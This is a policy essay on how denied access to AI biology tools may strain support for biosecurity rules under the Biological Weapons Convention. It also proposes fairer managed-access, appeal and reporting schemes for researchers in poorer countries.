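The argument about denial that week concerned export licences. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie reports that importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals, while exporting countries wanted to keep the final decision. Guthrie mentions no delegation complaining that it could not get an AI model. There also seems to be no public case elsewhere of a government claiming that being refused an AI model breached Article X.

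That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Guthrie's reports are summaries and many governments can't take part fully. The 33 experts from developing countries who attended under the treaty's sponsorship programme depended on money from six donors. Some delegations had only one person available while up to five groups negotiated at once. Scientists who can't use GPT-Rosalind, in Sierra Leone for example, may also never have met the diplomats who represent their country in Geneva.

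The UN General Assembly's votes on China's three resolutions on peaceful uses are a better guide to how widely governments share the older complaint. Each resolution passed without a yes vote from any Australia Group member. But the resolutions also covered nuclear, chemical and other technology, so a government might have voted yes for reasons unrelated to biology, let alone AI.

By contrast, the Assembly adopted another Chinese resolution without a vote in July 2024. It called for helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States was among its sponsors. Rich countries were evidently willing to endorse wider access to AI when the resolution focused on assistance and did not criticize their export controls. Endorsing it committed them to very little, though, because it wasn't binding and didn't promise anyone access to a particular model.

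### The American verification proposal

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how the system would work. In principle, software could compare satellite images, purchases, scientific papers and governments' declarations, and flag a site whose activities didn't match its stated purpose.

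The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026) sees a role for AI in overseeing laboratories, controlling exports and checking what governments report. It wants these uses to come with cooperation and assistance, so that countries can adopt them responsibly and fairly.

A government that cannot run a verification model has little reason to trust it, even if the model is usually right. Suppose a model flags a vaccine plant in Indonesia as suspicious. If only American officials can examine the model and its data, Indonesia has no way to show that the model made a mistake. A buyer is in much the same position when an Australia Group member refuses a sale on secret grounds.

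American positions in the Working Group have since been narrower than the speech might suggest. In February 2026 the United States proposed that talks on verification focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other delegations wanted verification to cover "all provisions", which for some included Article X. Inspectors might then also examine whether rich countries share their technology. Under the American proposal, verification would not have covered suppliers' refusals to supply it.

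### The last week of negotiations

By the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to the treaty's secretariat. Each agreed paragraph is provisional until delegations accept the whole report, so a dispute over the remaining 6.5 percent could undo agreement on the rest.

Transfer restrictions were perhaps the hardest subject. The chair first set them aside, then asked India, later joined by Norway, to look for a compromise. India was a plausible go-between because it belongs to the Australia Group but has long shared the critics' complaint. Its proposed text mostly reused wording that governments had already accepted at BWC review conferences or in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

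On the last day, delegations accepted a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" after the facilitators rewrote it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. They agreed to only one of its two sub-paragraphs. This was limited progress, since the two sides had never agreed on what the old language required, which is why both could accept it.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum would work better, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so countries that hold out for stronger promises on technology could end up in a forum that offers none.

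The Working Group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video address that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt it.

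If they succeed, governments could have a regular forum for complaints about AI. Under the October 2025 draft, all parties would meet in an advisory group on cooperation, where they could raise obstacles to carrying out Article X. A Kenyan delegate could report, for example, that Kenyan laboratories keep failing a company's identity check. The group could not order the company to change the check, but other governments would have to hear about the problem.

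### How resentment could weaken the rules

A grievance could do damage most quickly through the BWC's consensus rule, which lets any one party block a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 189 parties has a 0.5 percent chance of blocking a decision, independently of the others. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.995¹⁸⁹, or about 61 percent. If anger over AI access raised each party's chance to 1 percent, the figure would be 85 percent. A grievance that is slight in most countries can therefore still make a blocked decision much more likely. The true figures could be much lower, because governments watch one another and rarely want to block alone.

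A dispute over access could also hold up the treaty's work on AI risks. Guthrie notes that the cooperation and science mechanisms are now so closely linked politically that governments are unlikely to adopt one without the other. The science body would include a committee of up to 25 experts and could set up temporary groups on urgent subjects. If delegations fail to agree on cooperation, they will probably also lose the science body, which could have advised them on biodesign tools.

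Perceived denial could also weaken support for national laws. The BWC doesn't require screening of DNA orders or checks on who uses a model, so governments would have to pass laws for that. In a poor country, for example, a DNA-screening law would raise costs for local laboratories, while most of the protection would go to people elsewhere. A health minister drafting such a law might accept that if local scientists got better access to AI tools in return. If foreign companies keep turning those scientists away, opponents can more easily describe the law as unpaid work for rich countries. The minister would still have their own reason to pass it, since poor countries suffer badly in pandemics, but might put more urgent laws first.

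Laboratories can also give up on vetting without any government involvement. Suppose an application takes 20 hours and approval would save the laboratory 100 hours of work. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in five. Without published approval rates, a director in Dhaka has to rely on rumour. If the rumour is that foreigners nearly always get refused, the director may estimate the chance at one in ten and not apply, even if the real rate is 60 percent.

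Vetting can become worse at its main purpose when honest laboratories give up on applying. For example, 1,000 honest laboratories and one attacker might plan to apply. If 900 of the laboratories give up but the attacker, who wants the tool badly, still applies, the share of attackers among applicants rises from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100. A reviewer who noticed could become more suspicious of everyone left.

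The scientists who give up still need tools, and some will turn to models or DNA suppliers that don't check who is using them or why, as the researcher on the Nigerian Lassa project did with DeepSeek. One researcher switching does little harm if the work is honest. But if whole departments teach their students on unrestricted tools, researchers may resist later safety rules out of habit as well as resentment, and the companies that monitor for misuse would see less of what laboratories are doing.

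A country can withhold support for AI biosecurity rules without leaving the BWC. A state that withdraws from the treaty must give three months' notice and explain to the Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Withdrawal would also invite suspicion that the state wanted biological weapons, and no state has ever withdrawn. Ignoring a voluntary standard on AI tools requires no notice or explanation. A government can also remain a treaty member in good standing and attend every meeting without ever passing a law on DNA orders.

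### The failed protocol and what it proves

The best historical evidence that a dispute over denied access to technology can damage biosecurity comes from the talks on a compliance protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which ended in 2001. Non-aligned states wanted the protocol to support the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation as well as its ban on weapons. Their paper *Information to be provided in a declaration of implementation of Article X* (Group of NAM and Other Countries, 1999) set out what governments should have to declare about their cooperation. By the end of the talks, the draft protocol included provisions on training, disease surveillance, vaccines and technology transfer. The United States rejected it, partly to protect export controls.

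This precedent is awkward for warnings about AI, because a supplier, the United States, ended the talks. American officials also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets, so they might well have rejected it even if it had left export controls alone. The precedent suggests that a quarrel over access makes any agreement harder, because each concession to buyers can lose a supplier's support. It does not show that developing countries abandon biosecurity when they feel denied technology.

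By Bencini's dating, the deadlock lasted 21 years after the talks collapsed, ending in 2022. If AI tools became much more dangerous during a similar delay, it would matter little which side had caused the delay.

### Reasons for doubt

Countries have kept joining the BWC despite the dispute. Comoros and Kiribati became its 188th and 189th parties in 2025, leaving only eight states outside it. Participation in its voluntary transparency system has also grown. Governments filed 106 annual declarations about their biological activities in 2023 and 113 in 2024, when about three-fifths of the parties took part. If decades of export refusals had turned most developing countries against biosecurity, these figures would probably be falling.

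They are better evidence about the treaty than about AI rules, though. A country that has no intention of making a weapon gives up little by joining a ban on it. A DNA-screening law needs inspectors, software and a budget, so a grudging government could easily join the treaty without passing such a law.

Some of the obstruction in Geneva also has little to do with poorly funded laboratories. In December 2024, Russia blocked a plan for a special conference on the two mechanisms, using a reading of the Working Group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected. Guthrie reported that Iran and Russia were the two countries raising objections in the sessions before August 2026. The United States opposed letting donors that aren't parties, such as the European Union, contribute to the cooperation fund, and it alone held out against text on fair geographical representation among the scientific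 experts.

A government that wants to block a verification scheme for other reasons can invoke Article X, because demanding its right to development wins more sympathy than openly opposing inspections, which looks suspicious. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a government has, and it can have both. But the tactic works only because many other countries believe the complaint. A government that wanted to use AI access in the same way would need real cases of excluded scientists, and careless access rules could create them.

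Neglect may explain weak support for AI biosecurity rules better than resentment over denied access does. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* assessed 141 countries and found that 27 percent, or about 38, had a national AI strategy. None of the strategies addressed biosecurity, and neither did the African Union's draft policy or the guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian nations. The work predates the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so some countries have probably published strategies since.

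These governments don't seem to have considered AI controls at all. If they resented the controls, their strategies would probably mention them. NTI adds that rich countries had taken only first steps, mostly promising to assess risks and leaving small specialised models out of their strategies. Better access to AI tools would not fix this inaction. A ministry that has never thought about DNA screening needs someone to explain it and probably some money to carry it out.

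No study appears to have tested whether access to AI affects support for biosecurity rules. A researcher could ask officials in 30 countries why they had or hadn't adopted DNA screening, and count how many raised denial of access without being prompted. An experiment could offer some laboratories quick access to a restricted model and test whether this made them more willing to accept identity checks elsewhere. For now, the claim that denial will erode support for AI rules is a reasonable inference from the long dispute over access to fermenters and pathogens.

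### Would a few powers be enough?

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, considers an international agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic. Lewis argues that governments would first have to share a sense of the danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and then agree that they had to act. Lewis thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risk seriously with the United States, and that any deal without China would have limited value. Lewis also rules out starting at the UN, because each extra participant makes agreement harder.

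If Lewis is right, how officials in Accra or Dhaka feel hardly matters, because the talks that could produce an agreement would never include them. Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger very much. Biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable to use, and might infect the attacker's own side. These drawbacks should deter most governments but are less likely to deter individuals. Lewis's short list of past attacks leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

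China's position may be less fixed than Lewis suggests. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That warning falls well short of an offer to negotiate over biodesign tools.

How many countries must agree to a rule depends on what it controls. A few companies in the United States and China make the most capable language models, so those two governments could restrict the models without other countries' agreement. DNA suppliers, however, are spread across many countries and often have no duty to screen orders. Laboratories are spread even more widely. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore keep the strongest models from an attacker, but it could not make a supplier in a third country check the attacker's order.

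Controls set by a small group of powers could also cause resentment that makes wider rules harder to agree on. *Position*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls for an international registry of biological AI models, with the most capable ones open only to vetted users. It compares this system to export controls on dual-use technology. That comparison may reassure a reader in London, who sees export controls as tried and tested, but a diplomat from the Non-Aligned Movement is more likely to think of the Australia Group and resent the proposal, especially if the countries that own the models also choose the users.

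In return, the paper proposes an "International Bioscience Response Reserve" that would ensure fair access during health emergencies. But Article X isn't limited to emergencies. A Bangladeshi team studying Nipah virus needs tools between outbreaks, when there is still time to develop a vaccine, and a reserve that opened only in emergencies would not provide them then.

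## How can access be controlled without shutting out poorer researchers?

A developer may have sound reasons not to let everyone download a tool, even one that a Nipah researcher in Bangladesh needs. Several organisations have proposed ways to combine security with fair access, but few of these proposals have got past the planning stage. According to *Generative biology*, a World Economic Forum article by AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad, the world still had no coordinated managed access system for biology in October 2025.

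### Hosted access with computing included

Carter and Butchello's framework sets lighter checks for hosted access. They argue that hosting a tool can reach more people than a free download, because the host supplies the computers and an interface that non-programmers can use. Their interviewees gave the example of Galaxy, a free website where biologists run analysis software on shared machines. Ersilia's website for African chemists works on the same principle.

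Sharing computers also saves a lot of money. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 laboratories each need a $30,000 graphics processor for 100 hours a year. Buying one for each laboratory would cost $30 million, and each would sit idle about 99 percent of the time. A host could do all the work with 25 processors running a little under half the time, for $750,000 plus staff and electricity.

Hosting a tool also makes it less risky to admit unknown users. Because the host can monitor requests and close accounts, it can accept weaker evidence from a small laboratory it doesn't know.

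But Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that computing, software maintenance and user support would make a platform expensive to run. One group at a US national laboratory runs a computationally demanding epidemic model for federal agencies on request, and a shortage of computing power delays the work. A free platform with thousands of users could have long queues, and its host might be tempted to let paying customers go first.

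A hosted model can also become unavailable suddenly, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. A host could reduce this risk by keeping copies in several countries, or by agreeing in advance that a regional institution will take over if it withdraws. Neither arrangement helps if export law forbids moving the weights. The host country also affects who signs up. Carter and Butchello heard that some scientists abroad might struggle to join a platform run by the US government. They also heard that some researchers fear giving their names because their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

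A poor internet connection matters more for some tasks than others. A Lassa virus genome has about 11,000 letters, so a virologist in Freetown can send one over a weak mobile signal, and the job will keep running on the host's computer if the local power fails. Raw data from a sequencing machine are much harder to send, since uploading 10 gigabytes at 5 megabits a second takes about four and a half hours without interruptions. A host can cheaply let users resume broken uploads and collect their results later. A laboratory with no dependable connection would still do better with a small model on its own laptop.

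Without the weights, researchers also can't freely adapt the model to local strains, study why it fails or combine it with other software. Some hosts let users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without downloading it. But the user has to send unpublished data to the host, and the host has to check that the retrained model hasn't gained dangerous abilities. Students who only use models through a website also learn less about building their own.

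Researchers lose something when they can use a model only through a hosted version, but this is worth accepting when the alternative is no access at all. For a harmless tool, a developer can publish the weights and also offer a hosted version. Offering only the hosted version would hurt the few African laboratories that have learned to run such models themselves.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

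The most ambitious test of hosted access is the Pandemic Preparedness Engine (PPX), a planned AI platform for developing vaccines. According to *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026), the vaccine coalition CEPI leads the project with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub. The project launched at the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2026. AI agents would combine data from outbreak surveillance, laboratory work and clinical trials, then propose vaccine designs and ways to manufacture them. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

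In *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, Wahome says PPX would start with data on the virus families that include Ebola, Lassa and the coronaviruses, and would also cover Nipah and Rift Valley fever. Evo 2's developers left out all of these viruses, so PPX could give researchers in the affected countries something the open model lacks.

Wahome, who leads CEPI's work on AI, acknowledges that AI-powered vaccine development could widen the gap between countries by concentrating technology in a few of them. CEPI therefore plans a network of regional computing centres, which it calls AI factories. A foreign government would find it harder to cut off a centre in West Africa that held its own copy of the models than one that only passed requests to servers in Europe.

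Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users would face stricter verification for riskier data and tools. The same tiered system would protect patients' records, human genomes and companies' secrets. Combining the biosecurity, privacy and commercial checks could reduce paperwork for a small laboratory. But unless CEPI recorded its reasons, an applicant refused over a commercial licence might think the refusal was for biosecurity.

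Users who want the full range of PPX would also need legal agreements and a "close relationship" with CEPI and its partners, which favours institutions that CEPI already funds. CEPI's Vaccine Library, a planned collection of vaccine designs, has looser terms. According to JCVI's *Using AI to speed up vaccine development against Disease X*, outside developers may use the library if they agree to enable equitable access to the resulting vaccines.

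Participants at a workshop held by CEPI and the WHO Regional Office for Africa in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026 said that decisions about who should count as a trusted user must depend on context, and that representative, transparent and trusted bodies must oversee them. Carter and Olsen also want clear, objective criteria set in advance. These aims are in tension, because letting reviewers consider context also gives them room to make arbitrary decisions. CEPI could reconcile the aims by requiring every applicant to prove the same things but accepting different kinds of proof. For example, every applicant might have to show that a real institution supervises the work. A letter from the health ministry could establish that in Sierra Leone, as a university email address might in Britain.

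Representative oversight would be a bigger change, because the organisations that run PPX's secretariat are all based in Europe or the United States. They could easily ignore an African advisory panel, so African scientists would have more influence with seats on the body that sets the criteria and hears appeals.

Almost none of this is operational yet. Carter and Olsen write that technical development is just beginning and that CEPI is still developing its approach to governance. Details of the other safeguards, such as an AI agent that monitors for misuse, are likely to change. CEPI does have a template for assessing individual tools, *AI tool risk identification* (2026), and is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the platform.

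CEPI is also short of money. It needs $3.6 billion for its next strategy and had secured $1.1 billion, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*. The strategy covers far more than PPX, and regional computing centres would be easy to postpone if CEPI has to make cuts.

A companion project, the Global Pathogen Analysis Platform, would analyse pathogen genomes for free and leave users in full control of their data. The University of Copenhagen (2025) says its pre-trained AI tools will simplify complex analyses even where resources are limited. A Nigerian team could get help analysing virus sequences from its patients and keep ownership of the data. Interpreting a genome is usually less hazardous than designing one, so the platform could probably admit far more laboratories than PPX, with fewer checks.

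### Decisions by an outside committee

A company that decides who can use its own model may have commercial reasons to refuse some applicants. When Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2025, it had an outside body decide who could see the sensitive details. The study found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that DNA companies' screening software missed them. Other scientists needed the details to improve the software, but an attacker might have used them to evade it.

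Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a compromise in which IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, controls access to the data and code, which are divided into tiers by hazard. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms.

IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over the scheme if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, so access does not depend on the company's continued interest. A similar succession plan could protect users of a hosted model from losing access, although running a model takes much more computing than storing an archive of files.

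Microsoft gives no figures for requests, approvals or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee treats a Kenyan applicant fairly. The material also interests a fairly small group of specialists, whereas a popular protein model could draw thousands of requests and overwhelm a committee that reads each one carefully. A small international organisation with similar data told Carter and Butchello in an interview that it expected to spend staff time on every user and perhaps to pay lawyers to draft agreements and check export rules.

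### Reviewers who know the applicant

Whoever makes the decision, a good rule would be that software may accept an applicant but only a person may refuse one. Software would then clear most people within minutes, and a reviewer would ask the rest for other evidence. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 honest applicants, software rejected 1,131. Reviewing them all would cost about £83,000 if each review cost £73, the estimate for investigating a flagged DNA order. A large AI company could easily afford that, but many university groups could not.

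Human review also works badly if the reviewer recognises only famous institutions. An organisation closer to the applicant could help verify lesser-known ones. One candidate is the Pasteur Network, a group of research institutes with several members in Africa. In April 2026 it signed an agreement with CEPI to strengthen regional vaccine research, biosafety and biosecurity (Pasteur Network, 2026). The agreement does not give the network control over access to AI tools, but its institute in Guinea would be well placed to confirm that a four-person laboratory in neighbouring Sierra Leone exists and works on Lassa fever.

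*Know Your Scientist* proposes that a sponsoring institution supervise the user and share the blame for misuse. A regional institution that only confirmed facts about applicants would take on less risk, so it might help people it barely knows. Hosts of different tools could also accept the same confirmation. If each application takes 20 hours, a virologist who needs five tools spends 100 hours applying. If she instead spent 20 hours getting one confirmation and two hours on each host's form, she would need 30 hours.

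If a single regional institution vouched for researchers, it could favour friends or demand co-authorship, and an attacker would have to fool only that institution. Hosts should therefore accept confirmation from several organisations, keep monitoring how people use the tools, and let people apply directly if nobody will vouch for them.

Speakers at India's AI Impact Summit wanted laboratories' own institutions to do some of the oversight. At a session on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), a biosecurity specialist argued that a single authority "sitting somewhere in Delhi" could not do everything for a scientific system as uneven as India's. As one of several overlapping safeguards, the specialist wanted biosafety and information security officers, who already work at some institutions, to be prepared to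 deal with AI risks. Such an officer could quickly confirm a colleague's project to a tool's host, because they can visit the laboratory and ask about it.

Another panellist supported checks on the users of risky tools but called it a huge mistake to equate open source with danger, because laboratories with few resources depend on open tools. They preferred rules for particular capabilities over blanket restrictions on access.

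Local oversight would probably be weakest at institutions that already struggle to prove their legitimacy. A leading institute in Bengaluru may have a trained officer while a district college has none. Few governments could fill the gap at present. According to the Global Health Security Index, cited by AlBlooshi and colleagues, 94 percent of countries lack systems to govern biological research that someone could misuse. Local officers may also be reluctant to object when their own employer wants the tool. A regional body could train officers and check a sample of their decisions, but it would need permanent staff.

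### Appeals and emergencies

Even careful reviewers will refuse some honest applicants, who then need a way to challenge the decision. The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal includes deadlines and a right of appeal for pathogen data, and an AI developer could adopt both without waiting for a law. It might promise a decision within 10 working days, tell refused applicants what evidence was missing, and have someone outside the original team hear any appeal within another 20.

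A deadline for deciding on applications has little effect unless there is a consequence for missing it. A late decision could entitle the applicant to a less risky version of the tool, or send the case to an outside reviewer at the developer's expense. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model trained on dangerous viruses, because an attacker could swamp the reviewers with applications and wait for the deadline to pass. Explaining refusals helps honest applicants fix their applications, but it also carries some risk, since an attacker could use the explanation to prepare a better application. That risk is small when the explanation is only that the host could not confirm the applicant's employer.

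Ten working days may be too long in an epidemic. By 13 September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a close relative of Ebola virus, had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths. No licensed vaccine existed, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI awarded $3.9 million to three research projects, partly to strengthen modelling in Congo and Uganda. If a laboratory in Kinshasa had to wait 37 days for a restricted model, the average time for a US export licence in 2022, it would lose more than a third of the 100 days in which CEPI hopes to produce a vaccine.

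Hosts could grant access faster in an outbreak if they had already verified the laboratories likely to respond, which a regional body could list. When the World Health Organization or the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared an emergency, those laboratories would get hosted access the same day, for a fixed period and only for work on the virus involved. Other laboratories could start with lower-risk tools while awaiting review.

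Keeping such a list would require little beyond staff time. The arrangement could fail if officials trying to protect trade or tourism delayed a declaration, so hosts should also act on a request from a national laboratory that has confirmed cases.

### Who would pay

Applicants in poor countries shouldn't have to pay for these checks, because a fee would exclude many of the people that fairer checks would let in. A company that sells its models can treat reviews and appeals as a business expense, but university groups usually can't. Carter and Butchello therefore want research funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms where necessary.

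NTI has also asked governments to pay for such platforms. In its slides for the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), it named two American research funders that should support them. It also listed better ways to check whether unknown users are legitimate among the main needs. In a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) proposes that the US government build managed access infrastructure for federal biological data, partly to keep the United States innovative and avoid a national security liability. A government that funds access for those reasons will probably serve its own researchers first.

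Philanthropies and companies have paid for much of the work so far. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds the Global Pathogen Analysis Platform, Sentinel Bio supports CEPI's biosecurity work, and Microsoft endowed the IBBIS scheme. NTI vice president Jaime Yassif says the organization plans to develop a platform with partners to demonstrate managed access. Grants can start a platform, but most end after a few years. Platforms might last longer if they charged drug companies the full price and used long-term government grants to cover free access for poorer laboratories. An international body would have to choose the users, because the governments that paid might otherwise exclude their rivals.

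### What developers and governments should publish

Funders could also require hosts of AI biology tools to publish figures that would let outsiders check whether access controls are denying the technology to researchers in developing countries. Published criteria aren't enough. OpenAI, for example, says it considers "a range of governance and safety indicators" before granting special access for life-science research, but an outsider cannot tell from this who is given access.

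The approval rate alone can mislead, so developers and licensing offices should report how many applications they received, approved, refused and left undecided for each country, along with waiting times and reasons for refusal. Developers should also count forms that people started but never submitted.

| Invented figures for one year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Forms started | 1,000 | 100 |
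| Forms submitted | 950 | 50 |
| Approved | 760 | 40 |
| Refused | 142 | 3 |
| Withdrawn or undecided | 48 | 7 |
| Median wait for a decision | 5 days | 40 days |

Only 40 percent of people who start an application in Country B get access, compared with 76 percent in Country A. The developer approves 80 percent of submitted applications from both countries, but half the people in Country B who start the form never submit it. Those who submit it wait eight times as long as applicants in Country A. The developer could still truthfully claim to refuse Country B less often, because it refuses 6 percent of submitted applications from Country B and 15 percent from Country A.

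Knowing why hosts refuse people would help show what to change. If a host mostly refuses people because it can't confirm their employers, a regional institution could help. If it refuses them because a government told it to exclude their country, critics would have evidence of deliberate denial. Hosts should also separate biosecurity refusals from those over privacy or commercial licences, which PPX could otherwise conflate. Export licensing offices should publish the same figures by destination and type of item.

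Publishing application figures by country would carry a small privacy risk. If only two people applied from Sierra Leone, their colleagues might work out who they were, so a host could combine figures from several years or neighbouring countries. Publishing reasons in broad categories would give an attacker little help.

These figures would all leave out people who never opened the form. Comparing each country's applications with its output of life-science papers would give a rough idea of how many such people there are. With the host's agreement, an auditor could also submit pairs of test applications that were identical except for the applicant's country. If applications from Ghana were rejected more often than those from the Netherlands, this would show unequal treatment that a high overall approval rate could hide.
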